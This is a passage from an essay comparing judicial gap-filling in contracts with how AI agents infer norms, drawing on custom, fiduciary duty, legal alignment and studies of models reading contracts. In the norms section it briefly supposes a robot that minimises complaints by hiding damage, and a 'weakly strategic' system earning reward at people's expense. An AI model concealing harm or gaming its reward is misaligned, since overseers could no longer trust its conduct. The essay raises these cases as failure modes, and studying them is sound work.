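Richard Epstein, whom Korobkin quotes, argues for default rules that follow the dominant practice because people in the trade regard it as "making good sense for the standard transactions it governs". A judge deciding one case, or a robot with one view of a room, has much less experience to go on than they do.

Predictability is valuable too, even when the practice is mediocre, because people rely on it. But reliance is more often a reason to give notice of a change than a reason to avoid it. Suppose a better rule would save 1,000 firms $20 a year each, but 300 of them have spent $100 each on equipment that suits the old one. Changing the rule costs $30,000 and saves $20,000 a year, so it pays for itself in 18 months. If lawmakers announce the change two years ahead, some firms will avoid buying the equipment.

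The argument from hidden knowledge depends on how the practice survived. If people could easily try something else and mostly returned to the old way, its age is good evidence in its favour. But the students in Korobkin's study tended to keep whichever fee rule they started with, and the lawyers in Nyarko's kept whatever was in the template. A practice could last this way without anyone comparing it with an alternative. Age is even weaker evidence if one side had the power to impose the practice, or if people had adapted their wishes to it.

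### Custom as evidence but not the final standard

American courts have an established way to learn from custom without being bound by it, although it comes from the law of negligence. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the forecasts that sent other tugs into shelter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a court could require radios even if carrying them was not yet customary. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged", and courts must have the final say on what care requires.

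The court in this case defied custom less than Hand's words suggest, since the trial judge had found that radios were already almost universal on coastal tugs, partly because captains brought their own. Hand's principle has been more influential than the facts of the case, and it would let a court ask whether a practice still makes sense.

Hand's approach is harder to apply to contracts. Negligence law protects people who may never have agreed to a trade's habits, whereas merchants who follow a custom may have priced their deal around it. If the court in *Nanakuli* had rejected price protection as a bad idea, Nanakuli would have lost something it had reasonably counted on. Hand's approach suits machines better where the danger is to outsiders. For example, a robot shouldn't block the fire exit just because everyone in the office does.

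Gibson proposes a smaller change to copyright law, under which courts would examine why people bought licences before treating the licences as proof. A licence bought only to avoid a lawsuit would then count for little. This deals directly with the feedback loop and still lets courts use sincere practice as evidence. But courts would have to find out people's motives, which was already the main difficulty with the seller who accepts late payment.

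### Immutable rules and easier exits

An immutable rule can end a practice that nobody would abandon alone. If the law required the large shop to pay its farmers within 30 days, no farmer would have to risk asking. *A Theory of Mandatory Rules* distinguishes many ways to design such rules, including one-way rules that allow departures only in favour of one party. A one-way rule favouring the farmers would let the shop pay sooner than 30 days but not later. But people can't contract out of an immutable rule if it is mistaken or goes out of date, so it is a strong form of entrenchment. An immutable rule makes most sense where lawmakers are confident that the old practice is harmful.

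Making it easier to opt out is a milder remedy. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) calls the conditions for replacing a default "altering rules". He argues that lawmakers should consider the burden of opting out, the harm from various kinds of error and the effects on other people. A printed list of approved alternatives could reduce two causes of stickiness, because a buyer who ticks a standard box looks less suspicious than one who proposes her own clause, and courts would soon know what each box meant. The list would probably do less to reduce attachment to the default, since Korobkin's students kept their defaults even though changing them took no extra effort.

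A default that protects people can also fail if it is easy to opt out of. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, show that when information is hard to acquire, a default may become "slippery" instead of sticky, because people opt out without understanding what they are giving up. Willis discusses such a case in American banking, where regulators barred banks by default from charging overdraft fees on everyday debit-card purchases, but banks persuaded many customers to agree to the fees.

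Korobkin's suggestions include refusing to enforce a contract unless the parties have addressed the point, so that neither term is the default. He tested something close to this in the legal-fees scenario. When students had to write in one rule or the other, 65 per cent chose to have each side pay its own lawyers. That is the usual American rule, and Korobkin thinks they may have treated it as the status quo anyway, since people still know what is customary when there is no legal default.

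### Giving more weight to recent conduct

Courts and machines could also give new conduct more weight than old. The UCC already does this to some extent by ranking conduct under the present contract above conduct under earlier ones. A machine could multiply the weight of each year's evidence by a factor d, below 1, for every year since. If a firm paid after 60 days for nine years and after 30 days in the tenth, the new practice gets 10 per cent of the weight in a simple count. With d = 0.5, it gets about 50 per cent after one year and 75 per cent after two.

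A low value of d makes a practice easier to change, but it also makes it easier to mistake a bad month for a new norm. It also favours whichever party can change its conduct at will. The large shop, for example, could start paying after 90 days and soon point to its own recent behaviour. If AI agents do a growing share of the work, they will have influenced recent evidence more than older evidence, so an agent that discounts older files would learn mainly from other agents.

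A record of who did what would help with that last problem. If the record showed that Alice had made only five of the ten trips, the second robot would return to 97 per cent. Version-control systems, which store a software project's history, can already record who made each change, though not always whether an agent wrote it.

People can also state a new norm themselves. Gibson had expected filmmakers to stay stuck in the licensing loop, because each would need other filmmakers, insurers and distributors to stop insisting on licences. But in 2005, documentary makers published a detailed statement of what they considered fair use and persuaded insurers to accept it. Software maintainers have an easier task, because they don't need anyone else's agreement. If they add a line to the project's documentation instructing agents to use the new way of handling errors, agents should follow it even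 though 160 files still use the old one.

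## How far does the comparison between courts and machines hold?

When software maintainers write down a new convention, they tell an agent what their group now expects, which may differ from what any of them would choose alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield build their central argument on that difference. In their account, the hired carrier walks round the vase because she predicts that people in her community would punish or criticise her for breaking it. If she predicts that nobody would object, she goes straight through. The owner can make the same predictions, so both can sign a short contract without much risk. For example, both know that she doesn't have to finish the job if he locks her out.

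Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that machines need this ability too, and that learning individual preferences won't provide it. A preference belongs to one person, while a norm is a lasting pattern in how a group behaves. Suppose nine people in an office would each gain 1 point from using a colleague's mug, and its owner would lose 5. The net gain is 4 points, but people in most offices would disapprove of anyone who took the mug without asking. A defender of preference learning could answer that people also care about ownership, and that counting this makes the total negative. That may be true, but a robot would have to learn the norm about mugs to find it out.

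Norms also shape preferences. If Alice avoids the vase only because she expects blame, a robot that watches her will infer that she likes it. Both explanations predict the same detours until the vase's owner announces that he is throwing it away. Alice then no longer expects blame, but the robot keeps protecting the vase for her sake.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict how a community would judge an action, and that lose reward for actions it would judge wrongful. They don't suggest programming the community's norms into the machine, because norms vary too much between places and situations. They compare the lost reward to guilt, which lets people feel a penalty before anyone imposes one. The penalty would have to depend on what people would think if they knew everything, because a robot that only minimised actual complaints could break something and hide the pieces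 under the carpet.

### When the boxes hold medical supplies

Suppose the robot must get boxes of urgent medical supplies to an ambulance, and the last box will miss it unless the robot goes through the vase.

Preference inference can handle this case well if the robot also has general knowledge. Earlier ten-second detours show that people valued the vase at more than ten seconds of their time on an ordinary day, which sets a minimum for its value but no maximum. Suppose the vase is worth $200 to its owner, and the missing box would raise a patient's risk of dying by one percentage point. Even if the robot valued a life at only $1 million, the expected loss would be $10,000, so it should break the vase. This reasoning works even if the community has never faced such a case. RLSP couldn't reach this conclusion from the room alone, because the room contains no evidence of how people behave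 in an emergency.

The argument from norms is strongest on how to weigh the owner's loss against the patient's, which this calculation skips. They are different people, and nothing in the room shows how to compare their losses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on the economist Kenneth Arrow, point out that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on people's assessments of their own welfare. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values count. Most communities already accept that people may break property to save a life, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, mention necessity as a defence that can excuse breaking the law. The norm also requires the carrier to move the vase first if she has time and to tell the owner afterwards, details that the calculation leaves out.

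Here, the robot should break the vase under both approaches. The approaches would differ in a community that cared more about its own property than about the lives of outsiders. If the patient were an outsider, a robot that predicted sanctions would let the patient wait, while one that added up preferences would at least count the patient's. Norms seem better for settling who has a claim and which exceptions apply, and preferences for settling how much is at stake. A robot could use both as evidence, but its designer would still have to decide what it should do when they conflict.

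### Acting before anyone has been heard

In this argument, the robot is most like the carrier, who also has to act at once and alone. A court may later decide whether she was right, and by then it can find out what the boxes contained, what the vase cost and whether anyone was hurt. Each side also has a reason to bring up facts that the other would leave out. For example, Nanakuli needed the Shell manager's memo about bargaining over the old price as evidence, and Shell would hardly have volunteered it.

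When a robot decides how to treat a vase, no one argues for protecting it, as a party could in court. Developers could partly imitate a hearing through debate, in which models argue for different answers and a human picks the best-supported one. Stanczak and colleagues compare this method to adversarial legal reasoning. Debate could expose a bad inference from the agent's records, but it can't supply a missing fact if the models see only what the agent saw.

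### Whose side is the gap-filler on?

Contracting parties have rival interests, so they hide information and consider whether breaking the contract would benefit them. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, argues that an AI system's relationship with its user need not work like this. He looks instead to fiduciary duty, which requires people such as trustees, investment advisers and company directors to put someone else's interests ahead of their own.

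One fiduciary default gives the client any gain that arises from the relationship unless the client and fiduciary agree otherwise. Suppose a seller pays a shopping assistant $15 for recommending its kettle. Under this rule, the $15 belongs to the user. The rule works like a penalty default, because whoever runs the assistant can keep the money only by disclosing the payment and getting the user's consent.

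However, an assistant shares its user's interests only if its developer succeeds in designing it to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" whenever its reward differs from what people want, because it then earns reward at their expense. The robot that earns a point per box is weakly strategic, although it has no hidden plan. Kolt and colleagues add that developers train current systems to advance the developers' interests as well as to follow users' instructions.

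A judge normally has no stake in the result, which is largely why both parties can accept her decision. An agent that fills a gap in its own instructions is more like a carrier judging her own case. Fiduciary duty doesn't protect outsiders. Nay acknowledges that some users would instruct an AI system to harm other people, and he relies on public law to prevent this.

### Can people plan for it?

People who sign a contract know that a court may fill its gaps, and they expect the process to be neutral and fairly predictable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this makes them more willing to sign incomplete contracts. If they dislike the term a court would probably supply, their lawyers can write a different one into the contract.

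Users of AI agents have less information about how gaps will be filled than parties to a contract do. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents about how their models should behave, but Kolt and colleagues point out that detailed information about the specifications developers actually use isn't public. They propose a right of access to these specifications and to the standing instructions that developers give a model. Access would help researchers more than ordinary users, who won't read a long specification before asking an agent to tidy a folder. An update can also change how an agent fills the same gap, whereas courts publish the decisions in which they change their approach.

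### Reasons and appeals

Kolt and colleagues write that officials are required to explain their decisions because explanations make the decisions easier to oversee and more legitimate, and because they partly make up for the public's inability to watch officials at work. In American administrative law, whether a decision is lawful can depend on the reasons the agency gave for it.

A language model can also write out reasons, but these may not describe what produced its answer. According to Kolt and colleagues, current methods for explaining model outputs are often unreliable. Judges may also settle on a result first and find reasons later. But an appeals court can reject a bad reason whatever the judge privately thought, as the Ninth Circuit did when it reinstated Nanakuli's verdict. Later courts then have a ruling to follow or distinguish.

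An agent that decides to keep some old files usually leaves no precedent for the next agent. Some researchers are building collections of past decisions for AI systems to consult, which could help. For an appeal, the user would have to notice that the agent had made a decision, and somebody would need the authority to reverse it.

### Paying for a mistake

Nay cites Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it. Damages work well when a person carries a vase, because she can pay for it if it breaks, and knowing that she may have to makes her careful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such penalties are hard to apply to machines. A robot has no wages to lose, so its owner, operator or developer has to make any payment, and any incentive has to work through them.

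Money can't restore the only copy of a deleted file or make a leaked secret private again. People also cause irreparable harm, and the law tries to prevent it with licences, criminal penalties and orders that forbid an act in advance, as well as damages. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a requirement to get approval before an irreversible step.

The difference also affects how sure a gap-filler should be. A civil court generally needs to find a claim only more likely than not, which makes sense when a mistake in either direction costs about the same. Suppose wrongly deleting a file costs L and wrongly keeping it costs K. An agent should delete it only if the probability p that the user wants it gone satisfies:

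p > L / (L + K)

If L and K are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, the same as the civil standard of proof. If a wrong deletion does 99 times as much harm as wrongly keeping something, the threshold is 99 per cent, and an agent that used the civil standard would delete far too much.

### Training machines on legal standards

Several researchers want to use law to help AI systems fill gaps. Nay treats a user's goal as an incomplete contract and suggests completing it with broad legal standards such as "reasonable". For people, a precise rule takes more work to write than a standard but is easier to apply. Nay argues that for AI systems, most of the work of using a standard comes in training and testing the model, which can then easily apply it to situations nobody listed. The model would learn the standard from past rulings and apply it without waiting for a court.

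He built a system that converts court opinions into training examples, each consisting of a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. From an opinion about M&T Bank's employee retirement plan, the system labelled the bank's choice of committee members "unsure" and labelled adding the bank's own expensive, poorly performing funds "negative".

Labels based on court opinions need care because opinions are mostly about disputes and contain few examples of ordinary good conduct. Early in a case, a court may also rule on the assumption that one side's allegations are true, and a label based on that ruling could teach a model that the alleged conduct was proved.

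Stanczak and colleagues look beyond law to social norms in general. Their examples include a chatbot that recommends a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol, and one trained on pre-pandemic text that treats remote work as unprofessional. Both have absorbed norms from outside any one reward function, but the first applies the wrong community's norms and the second applies outdated ones. Stanczak and colleagues also warn against taking the contract comparison too literally, because it suggests two clear parties with a document to complete and can hide disagreement about who should set the terms. They want the people a system affects to help decide what it should aim for.

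Kolt and colleagues survey the wider field, which they call legal alignment. It covers AI systems that obey the law, use courts' methods of interpretation, or follow legal models of relationships such as agency. Agency law seems especially relevant to gaps because it sometimes requires a person acting for someone else to ask for clarification.

They regard law as a lower bound on good behaviour, since it doesn't address many questions that matter. For example, no statute is likely to settle whether emergency contacts should get through while a phone is on Do Not Disturb. Legal methods may be more useful here than legal rules. In one of their cases, an AI system is told only to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts from public information. The system could compare earlier cases and consider the purpose of the instruction.

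But lawyers disagree about how to interpret a text. A literal reader might conclude that public information isn't private, while a reader who considered the purpose would probably refuse to identify anyone. A developer who adopts legal interpretation still has to choose between these approaches. Researchers have only begun to test whether legal methods improve AI systems' behaviour.

### Language models as readers of contracts

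The work of courts and machines overlaps most directly when someone asks a language model what a contract means. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) applied models to agreements from well-known cases and argued that the models could find the ordinary meaning of words, measure ambiguity and fill gaps. Judges have also experimented with models. In an American insurance case about an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping".

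Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that small changes to the question or the model can reverse the answer, and that even a stable answer may not measure what people mean. They point out that a flawless survey of people who buy breakfast cereal still wouldn't reveal the temperature of the sun.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios, including one about whether a navigation device counts as a car "accessory". The researchers worded each question in nine ways and compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 people. Slight changes in format could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' judgements correlated at best moderately with people's. The models tested, GPT-4 and 14 with publicly available weights, were all much less capable than those of late 2026. The researchers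 also took each judgement from the first word of the answer, so the models had no chance to reason beforehand.

That experiment was about words that appear in a contract. In their 2026 study, Arbel and Hoffman tested gap-filling by hiding terms in three real contracts, writing disputes that depended on those terms, and asking readers to choose from four possible answers. One contract was between a rapper and a talent agency, and the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show didn't take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was to blame. The table combines their results with those Hoffman reports in *Contract MadLibs*.

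| Who answered, and with what | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Ordinary people, with the rest of the contract | About half |
| Experienced lawyers, with the rest of the contract | 59% |
| Language models, with the rest of the contract | 88% |
| Language models, without the contract | 68% |
| Language models, with a contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models beat chance by 63 percentage points with the contract and by 43 without it. About two thirds of their success therefore came from general knowledge of the terms such deals usually contain, which matches Arbel and Hoffman's estimate. The models also used the text, since when the researchers rewrote the contracts, the predictions moved with the new wording and away from the original term.

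In a larger test on 119 recent commercial contracts, the models were right 87 per cent of the time. They scored at least 95 per cent on promissory notes and credit agreements, but only 61 per cent on indemnification clauses, which parties negotiate more heavily. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed the usual market term. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially when the parties deliberately made an unusual deal.

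Experienced lawyers made a similar mistake. On a contract for tea bottles, they scored 37.5 per cent, while ordinary people scored 61.6 per cent. Many of the lawyers assumed that the buyer had to pay only for signed orders, which they thought was normal in the industry. But this contract also required the buyer to pay for bottles the manufacturer had produced from a forecast.

The experiment partly answers Grimmelmann and colleagues, because a hidden term provides a correct answer to compare with. But the parties had written that term, and it may have left traces elsewhere in the contract. For example, another section of the rapper's contract also stated that a cancellation didn't affect the agency's right to commission. A real gap may have no such trace, and the experiment provides little evidence about gaps that parties left because they disagreed.

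Accuracy also doesn't answer the objection about reasons. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that a judgment is legitimate because a judge worked from the sources to a conclusion, and that fluent text no longer shows that anyone did. If a court rules against a party because a model is usually right, the party has no reasoning to challenge.

Hoffman would treat a model's prediction as evidence and leave the decision to the judge. Each side could run its own query and disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, and the judge would weigh the results. The parties could then contest the model's answer at a hearing, receive reasons for the decision and appeal it, which they can't do when an AI agent works alone.

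Arbel and Hoffman also propose "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties name in advance the model whose reading will carry weight. Neither side could then shop for a favourable model after a dispute began, and both could check before signing how the model would fill the gaps. Silence would still be hard to interpret, because a party who saw the prediction and said nothing may have accepted it, or may have disliked it and hoped the problem would never arise. In a long contract such as Hart's coal contract, the named model would probably be obsolete by the time a dispute about ash arose.
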